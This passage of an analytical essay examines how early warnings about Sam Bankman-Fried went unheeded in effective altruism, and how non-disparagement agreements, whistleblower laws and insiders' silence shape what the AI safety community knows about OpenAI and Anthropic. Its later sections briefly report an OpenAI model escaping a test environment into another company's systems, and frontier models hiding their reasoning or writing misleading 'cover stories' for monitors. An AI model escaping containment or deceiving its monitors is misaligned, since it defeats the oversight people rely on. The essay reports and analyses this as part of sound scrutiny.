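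Bankman-Fried belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It funds work on global poverty, animal welfare and the risks of advanced AI. In 2013, the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, convinced Bankman-Fried, then a student, that he could do the most good by taking a well-paid job in finance and giving his money away.

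Alameda grew out of this idea. Bankman-Fried started it in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and they planned to donate half the profits. According to TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, almost all the early staff were effective altruists. Two donors from the movement provided the first money, a $6 million investment and a $110 million cryptocurrency loan. In 2022 FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, gave the movement's causes more than $160 million in under nine months.

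### What Alameda's managers wrote in 2018

Alameda's managers fell out with Bankman-Fried within months. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, told TIME that they did not know how much money they had and lacked a clear record of their trades. Early executives believed he had agreed to keep only 40% of the firm, but two people said he had registered himself as its sole owner.

In April 2018 four Alameda Research executives called Sam Bankman-Fried into a conference room in Berkeley, offered to buy him out and threatened to resign if he stayed. In a planning document for the meeting, they accused him of "gross negligence", misreporting numbers, dismissing calls for better accounting and failing to tell investors about poor performance. They wrote that most employees thought he was unethical, and that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He listened in silence and refused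 to leave the firm the next day. The management team resigned, as did roughly half of the firm's 30 employees.

People who left did not all have the same complaint. In the online discussion of MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), one commenter had understood that the managers quit because Bankman-Fried would not tell investors about a missing $4 million. Ben West, who was on the management team, looked up the agenda of the resignation meeting and found nothing like that. He remembered a bad chief executive who played video games instead of talking to him, and a firm that made less money than it would have by holding bitcoin. An outsider who asked several of these people why they left could have concluded that the dispute was about honesty or that it was about management.

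### Warnings to the movement's leaders

TIME reports that in the weeks before the confrontation and the months after it, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to three leaders: MacAskill, Nick Beckstead (who later ran the Future Fund) and Holden Karnofsky (then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy). At least three people warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. Mac Aulay's concerns included Bankman-Fried's honesty, the broken promise about ownership and inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

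Some of TIME's sources said the leaders treated the warnings as an ordinary start-up squabble, or as one person's word against another's. Bankman-Fried was on the board of CEA's American arm at the time and left it in 2019. In emails that TIME saw, someone wrote that they had raised doubts about his trustworthiness directly with MacAskill, who dismissed the concerns as "rumor". *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (Semafor, 2022) reports that CEA's trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices in 2018 and took no action. (Bankman-Fried was an investor in Semafor.)

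The evidence for these events varies in quality. The planning document and the emails were written before the collapse, so hindsight cannot have influenced them. Accounts of what people told MacAskill in conversation come mainly from interviews given after the collapse, many of them anonymous.

In July 2022, four months before the collapse, someone warned in a private channel for the movement's leaders that Bankman-Fried's reputation was very bad in some circles and might get much worse. The writer admitted to having no data on this. Unlike the 2018 document, the passage later quoted in the *New Yorker* gave readers nothing they could check.

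### What the warnings got right and what they missed

The managers were right about the accounts and the controls. John Ray, who took charge of FTX in bankruptcy, told Congress he had never seen "such an utter failure of corporate controls". The SEC alleged that FTX made no meaningful distinction between its customers' money and Alameda's. Bouscal recalled that Alameda had kept its operating and trading money in "one pool" in 2018.

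The planning document also predates the fraud, which prosecutors dated from 2019, the year Bankman-Fried founded FTX. Few of the cases in earlier sections include a warning written before the misconduct began. If he was already misleading investors in 2018, as the document alleges, the managers knew of one deception, and their description of him also fitted a much larger one that had not yet begun.

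But none of the early employees who spoke to TIME had expected a criminal fraud on this scale, and one said there had been no "smoking gun". The single pool of money was also less damning in 2018 than it looks now. The forum user David Manheim pointed out that a firm trading on its own account normally has no reason to keep separate pools. Bankman-Fried had no exchange customers' deposits to misuse until he had an exchange.

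If MacAskill heard a fair sample of opinion, people inside the movement also seem to have had misgivings about only one of the four offenders, Bankman-Fried. Three other executives, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty. MacAskill writes that he had heard no misgivings about these three, and that everyone who spoke of Singh found him kind, thoughtful and honest.

### Why success counted against the warnings

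The people who left Alameda had also forecast that the firm would fail, and for four years that forecast looked badly wrong. Bankman-Fried became a billionaire, and well-known investors such as Sequoia and BlackRock put money into FTX. According to MacAskill, this suggested that the early critics had been mistaken or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Several of those critics told MacAskill after the collapse that they had thought so too. One former employee wrote in March 2023 that he had "conceded epistemic defeat" before the collapse, because Bankman-Fried had won their biggest concrete disagreements.

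The departing managers had in effect claimed both that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and that his business would fail. FTX's success was good evidence against the prediction of failure but little evidence about his honesty. Some of that success came from the dishonesty, since he was using customers' money to pay for Alameda's trading, his own investments and political donations. People seem to have judged the critics by their prediction about the business because it was easier to check.

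Investors' backing of FTX was weaker evidence of its honesty than it appeared. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 25% chance that an exchange is a fraud and will become worthless, and a 75% chance that its shares will triple in value. Every $100 she invests will return 0.75 × $300 = $225 on average, so she should buy despite her suspicion. A customer who leaves $100 on the same exchange can get back at most $100, and gets back $75 on average. A commenter on Rebecca Kagan's *Quick update on leaving the board of EV* (2024) makes a similar argument, and adds that investors may benefit from a chief executive who is willing to break the law, since they don't risk prison.

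Another commenter there cites an accounting lecturer who read FTX's audit reports for 2021. The audits were also reassuring, but the auditors stated in the reports that they had given no opinion on FTX's internal controls.

### Forecasts of 10%, 5% and about 1%

Jonas Vollmer, who had headed the movement's grant-making body EA Funds, kept a log of his predictions. In November 2021 he put the risk that FTX's customers would lose their funds at 10% a year, and in March 2022 he lowered it to 5%. In the discussion of MacAskill's post, he first wrote from memory that he had predicted losses for investors but not for customers, then corrected himself after checking the log. He had remembered showing less foresight than he did, whereas after a scandal one usually expects people to remember showing more.

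Vollmer knew of specific problems, such as reckless spending and large purchases of FTX's own digital token that propped up its price. But he expected losses from hackers or bad investments, and it never occurred to him that FTX might be mixing its customers' money with its own. He lowered his estimate because FTX survived a crash in cryptocurrency prices, Sequoia invested and the company passed an audit. He kept some of his savings at FTX and lost part of them.

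The public forecast was lower. It came from Metaculus, a website that scores users on the accuracy of their forecasts. *Will FTX default on an obligation to hand over their users' assets* (Metaculus, 2021) asked whether FTX would do so by the end of 2022. The question was open from 24 May 2021 to 22 March 2022, and 39 people made forecasts.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Vollmer, November 2021 | FTX customers lose funds | 10% a year |
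| Vollmer, March 2022 | FTX customers lose funds | 5% a year |
| Metaculus, 39 forecasters | FTX defaults to users by end of 2022 | 2% (range 1% to 5%) |
| Metaculus, March 2022, as MacAskill cites it | The same | 1.3% |

Metaculus also asked whether two other large exchanges would default on an obligation to hand over their users' assets. Forecasters gave Binance a 5% chance of defaulting and Coinbase a 3% chance, so they thought FTX was the safest of the three.

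FTX's collapse favors Vollmer's estimate over the Metaculus forecast, but one outcome does not establish that he was the better forecaster. His estimate of a 5% risk per year comes to about 3.9% over the nine months that remained when the Metaculus question closed. That is three times the Metaculus forecast of 1.3%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3 in his favor. But someone who gave every exchange a 90% chance of failing would have beaten both forecasts on this question, and would have been badly wrong about other exchanges.

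A forecaster is well calibrated if about 5% of the events they rate at 5% actually happen, which can't be checked with one event. Even 100 exchanges that fail independently might not be enough. If the true risk were 1.3%, we would expect one or two failures, and if it were 3.9%, about four. If we took three or more failures as support for the higher figure, we would be wrong 14% of the time if the lower figure were true and 25% of the time if the higher one were. The Binance and Coinbase questions don't help, because Metaculus resolved both as ambiguous.

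Forecasters may also have agreed because they shared a blind spot. In *How could we have avoided this*, a forum thread from the month of the collapse, one participant argued that effective altruists' main mistake was that very few of them had thought misconduct at FTX was worth discussing, so few had estimated its probability at all. Sceptics also had no easy way to shift the consensus by betting against it. Vollmer thought the best available bet was to short FTX's token on Binance, which meant trusting Binance with the funds.

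### What the leaders and the investigations said

MacAskill's account differs from TIME's on two important points. He says he heard about the Alameda dispute only afterwards, while TIME's sources say the warnings to him and other leaders began before the confrontation. He also lists complaints that Bankman-Fried was reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and too keen to double down, but none about his honesty, which TIME's sources say Mac Aulay specifically raised. Several people who had left Alameda or reduced their investment read a draft of MacAskill's account and told him it was accurate.

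MacAskill's other reasons for discounting the dispute mostly concern what the critics did afterward. He regarded the main investor involved as his most reliable source, and that investor kept some money in Alameda and told him there was no need to remove Bankman-Fried from CEA's board. In 2022 former critics advised the Future Fund, accepted its grants or traded on FTX. When Elon Musk asked MacAskill that year whether he would vouch for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill answered "Very much so!" He now blames a halo effect and his own readiness to trust too much, and thinks it would have helped more to know that FTX had no working board, risk department or chief financial officer.

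Accounts also differ on how MacAskill treated Mac Aulay. Bouscal told TIME that he had "basically threatened" her in a phone call in late 2018. In a podcast interview that a commenter quotes under *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill said that the call had been heated, that Mac Aulay did not think he had meant to intimidate her, and that he remembered it being about something other than Alameda. Another commenter found that last claim hard to believe.

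Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that included CEA, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. The firm reviewed tens of thousands of documents and interviewed dozens of people. Zach Robinson's *EV updates* (2023) includes the only published finding, that there was no evidence anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the criminal fraud. Robinson, who ran the American charity, withheld the rest to protect confidences and legal privilege. The finding is narrower than the question TIME raised, because someone could have heard that Bankman-Fried was a liar without knowing about the fraud. The charities repaid $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

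The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, found in its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) that the British charity's trustees had acted quickly and diligently after the collapse. But it also found that before the collapse, two trustees had roles in FTX's philanthropy, the charity gave no formal training on conflicts of interest, and until October 2022 it did not require new trustees to disclose them. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone had acted against the charity's interests. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024), Robinson acknowledges that the organisation made mistakes, describes stricter checks on donors and says that it has no plans for further investigations.

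### Did money and status mute the warnings?

Several of TIME's sources thought Bankman-Fried's standing and wealth had protected him from criticism. One early employee kept quiet because his standing in the movement, and his friendship with MacAskill, made criticism risky for anyone who wanted to work there later. Someone who did warn others recalled Bankman-Fried boasting that the movement's leaders would believe him over his critics. Organisations connected to MacAskill received about $33 million from the Future Fund. A former colleague of MacAskill's told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he had not been so rich.

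Bankman-Fried did not yet have a fortune in 2018, so money explains the decisions made that year less well than it explains the silence in 2022. Internal politics may have mattered more in 2018. A senior member of the community said some leaders already distrusted Mac Aulay because of conflicts during her time at CEA.

A commenter called huw objected that the critics' later behavior, which MacAskill had used in his argument, is no evidence of what they believed, because staying close to FTX meant staying close to money. This is persuasive for critics who took grants or advised the Future Fund, and it would apply in any field that relies on a few large donors, as AI safety research does. It does not explain why some former critics kept a large part of their own savings on FTX. They must have thought their money was safe, although they may have reassured one another, as in a cascade.

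Warnings also failed to spread for more ordinary reasons. Vollmer told one person everything he knew and later found they had forgotten most of it. Others were busy or afraid to share sensitive information. Vollmer suspects that little of what he knew reached MacAskill, partly because people saw MacAskill as a supporter of Bankman-Fried. Vollmer approached CEA's community health team, but it was short of resources, and another commenter doubted that judging a business had ever been its job.

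### Whether gossip could have caught the fraud

One commenter on Kagan's post argued that rumours are a poor way to detect fraud, and that nobody would trust a bank whose main safeguard was the hope that its executives would hear gossip. Another replied that "rumour" was a misleading word for reports from people who had worked with Bankman-Fried and seen him be dishonest.

Hardly anyone could have told others about the fraud. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the Mintz investigation, notes that the three executives who testified against Bankman-Fried said only they and he had known of it. Everyone else could at most describe his character and how he ran his companies.

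Those descriptions could still have justified a closer look. A third commenter thought a competent forensic accountant would probably have been alarmed by the mixed bank accounts within a few days at FTX. After US prosecutors charged an earlier cryptocurrency donor, CEA had already hired a firm to research anyone who gave more than $20,000 a year, but researching a donor's background doesn't involve inspecting his company's books. Before accepting millions of dollars from FTX, a charity could have asked for independent assurance that the company kept customers' money separate, without first deciding whose account of the 2018 dispute to believe.

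## How inside knowledge of AI developers reaches the community

Few people at FTX could have told others about the fraud, whereas thousands of employees at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) see something of how their company treats safety. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, forum writers and company staff who work on or discuss risks from advanced AI. Most of them have never worked at either company, so they depend on what insiders are willing and legally free to say.

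### Who sees what

| Group | What they can see | What they may gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Current staff | Unreleased models, internal tests and debates | Salary, shares, promotion, influence over later decisions |
| Former staff | How the company worked until they left | Shares they still hold, references, lawsuits |
| Outside evaluators | Models and data that the company chooses to show them | Access to the next model |
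| Grant-funded researchers | Published work and what friends tell them | Grants, future jobs at the developers |
| Staff of rival developers | Their own company, and often a former employer | Shares in a competitor |
| Journalists | Documents and interviews from sources | Readers, and the trust of those sources |
| Forum writers | Public documents and private conversations | Standing in the community, friendships, sometimes grants |

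A current employee who objects to a decision risks being fired, and outsiders may never learn whether the objection was the reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her opposing a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies.

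Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In the online discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post about the company's exit agreements, she wrote that many researchers and employees, herself included, had felt unable to share honest criticism beyond a few trusted people. The strongest reason she gave was ordinary confidentiality, which covers anything a person has seen inside a company. She also described informal pressure, since a developer can become less keen to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. She added that many researchers want to be seen as neutral experts, not campaigners.

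Shares give staff a direct interest in their employer's reputation. While a company is private, they can usually sell their shares only when it arranges a sale. Barnes sold her OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, but she had to wait for a chance to sell. OpenAI had not let her donate them. Anthropic has since gone public, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Bad news can now lower the value of its employees' shares within minutes, but the listing also makes it easier for them to sell and speak freely, and gives short sellers a reason to look for problems.

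Researchers outside the companies often depend on a few donors. The field's largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that the funder no longer minded criticism of OpenAI, but that criticising Anthropic was slightly risky. Habryka had inside knowledge, but he also had a grievance because his own organisation could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy.

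People who move between developers know a lot about their old employer and have a stake in its competitor. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, declared that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about his knowledge of and involvement in company practices. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, which is a reason to look for confirmation, but he had seen the events himself and made the statement under his own name in a court filing.

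Journalists and watchdog groups collect insiders' accounts, and readers can easily mistake a collection for new evidence. Nolan (2025) describes "The OpenAI Files", in which two nonprofits compiled legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts to question OpenAI's leadership and commitment to safety.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. According to her account, quoted in Willison (2024), anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their *vested equity*, the stake in the company that they had already earned. For many people it was probably worth millions of dollars.

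*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* dates the company's non-disparagement agreements to 2017 at the latest and quotes terms under which employees promised to keep the agreement secret "now and forever" and accepted liability for all damages OpenAI might incur if they broke it. A former employee from 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, wrote that he had owned no equity and that only people who left after 2019 had faced threats to theirs.

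Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. His willingness to risk that money is good evidence that he was sincere, but it does not show that his opinion of the company was right.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then obtained leaked papers in which Altman and other senior executives had signed off on the company's power over equity, Gizmodo reports. His signature makes his explanation harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read the provision. Some departing employees had only a week to decide.

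On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed its exit papers. According to NBC Los Angeles, the company said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release people from existing clauses unless the clause was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress the agreements had caused.

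*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that more than 500 people may have signed non-disparagement agreements with the company, but only five had publicly confirmed their release when the post appeared. One former employee explained a possible reason. The company's e-mail had freed him to criticise OpenAI but not to mention that the agreement had existed, so he asked for permission before telling anyone.

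For years, then, possibly hundreds of insiders knew something damaging about OpenAI that never became part of its reputation, even in a community that talks about the company constantly.

### Similar agreements at Anthropic

A few weeks later Habryka, citing private information, wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. The researcher Neel Nanda confirmed that he had signed one when he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months. He received a cash payment in exchange, and nobody threatened to take away pay he had already earned. He wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered declining.

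Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. It had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, and had begun removing them that June because they conflicted with its mission. He said anyone who had signed was free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could disclose them.

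Habryka called the word "unclear" a straightforward lie. Nanda, a former employee, wrote that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to mention its existence. Anthropic then clarified that it did not deny using confidential agreements. It fully released Nanda from his agreement when he asked.

Several participants thought Anthropic's conduct was much less serious than OpenAI's. One pointed out that standard severance templates from leading law firms and investors contain both clauses, and that someone who turns down severance pay loses a few weeks' or months' salary rather than years of earned equity. But secrecy has a similar effect on outsiders trying to judge either company, whether the company obtained it with a threat or a payment.

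### What silence is worth

In an invented example, ten people have left a developer, and each decides independently whether to criticise it in public. Each has a 30% chance of doing so if the developer handles safety badly and a 5% chance if it handles safety well. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, in the first case and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, in the second. Their silence multiplies the odds that the developer handles safety well by about 21.

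If all ten have signed an agreement that makes them a tenth as likely to speak, each one's chance of criticizing the developer falls to 3% if it will behave badly and 0.5% if it will behave well. The chance that nobody speaks is then 74% in the first case and 95% in the second. Silence now multiplies the odds of good conduct by only 1.3, so it provides almost no evidence. An outsider who doesn't know about the agreement will still treat the silence as strong reassurance.

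The agreement does not make criticism less informative in this example. With or without it, a former employee of the bad developer is six times as likely to criticize the company as a former employee of the good developer. One person who speaks despite a legal threat can therefore be more informative than nine who stay silent.

The clauses themselves probably suppressed less than one would infer from the numbers. Barnes had signed OpenAI's agreement but assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and said fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. Another participant argued that people in government or evaluation jobs avoid attacking particular companies anyway. The post's list of possible signers included senior people at the American and British government institutes that test AI models. Even if the agreements never influenced their work, outsiders could not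 have known about the possible conflict of interest.

The "canaries" in the post's title are public statements by former employees that they are free to speak. If nearly everyone who can make such a statement does so, outsiders can tell whose silence may be involuntary. The method fails if people who are free to speak don't bother to reply.

### Channels opened since 2024

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted how little detail they gave about what they had seen, so readers learned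 that these insiders distrusted their companies but got few observations to check.

Anthropic already had an internal channel by then. An employee explained in the LessWrong discussion that staff could use an outside platform to report anonymously if the company broke its own safety policy. Reports went to the executive responsible for the policy or, if the reporter did not trust him, to the board. The board contact was Daniela Amodei, the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, and participants suggested adding a more independent contact.

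California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some of these protections legal force. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two tiers. Any employee may report a violation of the act, but only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

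According to Tech Policy Press, large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel, give the person reporting monthly updates, and inform directors at least quarterly, except any director the report accuses. Legislators removed contractors from the protections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

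The law, as published by FindLaw, allows covered employees to take their concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not list journalists, outside researchers or the public. A concern could therefore lead to an investigation without affecting the company's reputation until officials publish something.

European rules go further in this respect. Since August 2026, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects employees, contractors and former staff, including in some circumstances when they go public, for example after the authorities have failed to act. The European Commission's AI Office also accepts anonymous reports through an encrypted channel. But the directive covers only reports of breaches of law, so it may not protect someone who fears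 a dangerous but legal decision.

The main US federal proposal would remove that requirement. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to people's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and extended it to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protections, consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

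In a recent incident, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and told a government body.

By mid-October, the House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. Congress has considered suspending state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). This could weaken California's rules before any federal replacement has been tested.

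### Two dozen anonymous sources

Despite the new legal channels, insiders still speak anonymously to reporters. Citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, Mills reported in Axios on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models were safe to release. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and some people thought training should stop altogether.

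OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may hold back even when doing so harms its own interests. It also said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

An article's two dozen sources may count as only a few independent ones if they took part in the same internal debates. They are also a small share of the two companies' employees, and worried employees have more reason to call a reporter than satisfied ones. Someone who thinks nobody should train more advanced models will distrust every developer that does, so their opinion reveals little about which company is more likely to break its word.

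An evaluator with access could check some of what the sources described. They said, for example, that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Their fear that executives will choose profits over safety is a prediction, and its accuracy will be clear only once the executives have faced that choice.

Employees can openly share some of what they know. Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote under his own name in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. The harsher claims about executives in Mills's article come from people who would not give their names. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on long-term risks, wrote publicly in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but only after he resigned.

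### How AI developers differ from the firms in earlier studies

The statistical studies of fraud covered thousands of firms, while the AI safety community mostly discusses about five developers. This narrow focus should make the community's opinions better informed, because many people follow each company for years and know its leaders, policies and past disputes. But with so few companies, the accuracy of those opinions is very hard to measure. If two of the five developers broke a major promise, and they were exactly the two that the community distrusted, someone who picked two names at random would still do equally well one time in ten.

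The people who judge these companies have unusually close social ties to one another. A researcher may work for one developer, move to another, and later evaluate both for a government, with friends at each. These ties can help specific observations spread quickly, but they also spread mistakes and make people reluctant to accuse a friend or a future employer, as happened with FTX. On balance, they probably make the community's shared opinions, especially favorable ones, less reliable than the number of people who hold them would suggest.

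People who judge AI developers also get little feedback on whether they were right. A short seller learns within months or years whether a bet has paid off, and the SEC eventually publishes findings on at least some accounting frauds. No regulator keeps a comparable record of AI developers' broken safety promises, and even people who have read the same agreement can disagree about whether the company described it honestly. Wrong opinions can therefore survive for years, and it is hard to learn whose judgment to trust, which should make reputations less reliable.

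The stakes are also changing quickly, which weakens forecasts based on past behavior. In the simple model of trust, a firm keeps its word until the gain from breaking it is large enough. Nanda left Anthropic in mid-2022, before it had released a chatbot to the public. By late 2026 Anthropic was a listed company with models that some of its staff considered too dangerous to release. Someone who left when Nanda did could accurately describe how its leaders behaved then and still know little about what they would do under today's pressures.

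## What the AI community expected of developers and what they did

People in the AI safety community have been judging AI developers for about ten years, and some of their judgments can be dated. The table compares several of these, including favorable ones, with what had happened by December 2026. Opinions written down before the events are the best evidence.

| Who | When | What they expected | What happened | Written down beforehand? |
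|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | A grant and a board seat would give it influence over OpenAI | Its board member left in 2021, and a later board failed to remove the chief executive | Yes |
| Two early investors and a blogger | Around 2022 | Anthropic would not release models ahead of its rivals' | It did so in March 2024 | No |
| A LessWrong writer | 2023 | Nobody could change OpenAI's culture | Its main long-term safety team broke up in May 2024 | No, published in 2024 |
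| Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur | July 2023 | OpenAI would give one safety team 20% of its computing power | The team reportedly got 1% to 2% | Yes |
| Protesters at Meta's office | September 2023 | Meta would keep publishing powerful models for anyone to copy | In 2025 it set limits on this | Yes |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | October 2023 | Policies like Anthropic's would make developers pause when necessary | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 | Yes |
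| Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI | Autumn 2023 | Sam Altman would not tell the truth | Altman kept his job, and disputes about his honesty continued | Yes, in secret |
| Governments at the Seoul AI summit | May 2024 | Developers would publish safety frameworks by February 2025 | Meta and Google did, but xAI had only a draft | Yes |
| The same LessWrong writer | 2024 | 40% chance that by 2028 leaving OpenAI will look clearly right for safety researchers | Not yet known | Yes |
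| Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic | Late 2025 | Anthropic would drop promises to keep up with rivals, and do so quietly | It dropped one in February 2026, but announced it | Yes |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator | August 2026 | Developers would change or ignore safety thresholds when crossing them looked harmless | Anthropic acknowledged meeting one in November | Yes |

These cases cannot give a hit rate, because people mostly remember the judgments that later events made interesting.

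### Early support for OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that it expected to achieve more through the partnership than through the money. It also disclosed personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers who advised it, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, shared a house with Karnofsky, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

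The influence did not last. The Amodeis left with several colleagues around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic, and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. In November 2023 a board that included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

The grant is weak evidence that the funder expected OpenAI to behave well, because a funder who fears that a company will be reckless has more reason to want a seat on its board. Career advice is also a poor guide to what people expected. The charity 80,000 Hours advertised jobs at OpenAI for years, and in 2024 critics asked it to stop. One participant in that debate argued that the fewer safety-minded people wanted to work there, the stronger the case for each one who did. Another replied that junior staff could change almost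 nothing and would only make the company look responsible. The two could have disagreed about this even if they held the same low opinion of OpenAI.

### What insiders thought of OpenAI

Some of the harshest early judgments of OpenAI stayed private for years. One dates from 2019, when Microsoft was about to invest. OpenAI's charter promised that if another safety-minded project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Amodei, then a senior researcher there, made protecting this promise his top safety demand, and Altman agreed.

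As the deal closed, Amodei discovered that it gave Microsoft the power to block any such merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he later told the *New Yorker*, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made a colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Amodei now runs OpenAI's closest rival, so his recollection needs checking, and the contract could show whether the provision was there.

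In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, sent other board members memos about Altman. One listed a "consistent pattern" of behavior, starting with "Lying". He sent the final versions as disappearing messages because he feared others would see them. The memos record his opinion before the disputes of 2024, but almost nobody outside the board could have used them to predict Altman's conduct.

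OpenAI's employees appeared to hold the opposite view. After the board dismissed Altman, more than nine in ten signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The staff then expected to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and most had never seen Altman deal with the board. An outsider who counted the signatures would have had the impression that insiders trusted him.

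Early in 2023, a LessWrong writer talked to people at three developers about how their companies handled safety. He thought Anthropic's leadership might be worth investing in and Google DeepMind's was "at least vaguely in the right place", although its culture was not very unified. He saw no hope of changing the culture at OpenAI. He published these impressions only in 2024, after the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements. By then, anyone who had formed a good impression of OpenAI in 2023 had much less reason to publish it.

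Even if he remembered the conversations perfectly, they may reflect what people already knew more than what they predicted. OpenAI's secret exit agreements already existed, and its staff could see how the company ran. The impression was still useful, because an outsider in 2023 would have learned something true about OpenAI from it. But nobody could act on it until it was public.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

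In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. It promised that, over four years, this work would get a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Computing power, or compute, is the scarcest resource in AI research. Shapira criticised the plan that month in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, but assumed that the 20% would go to the new team.

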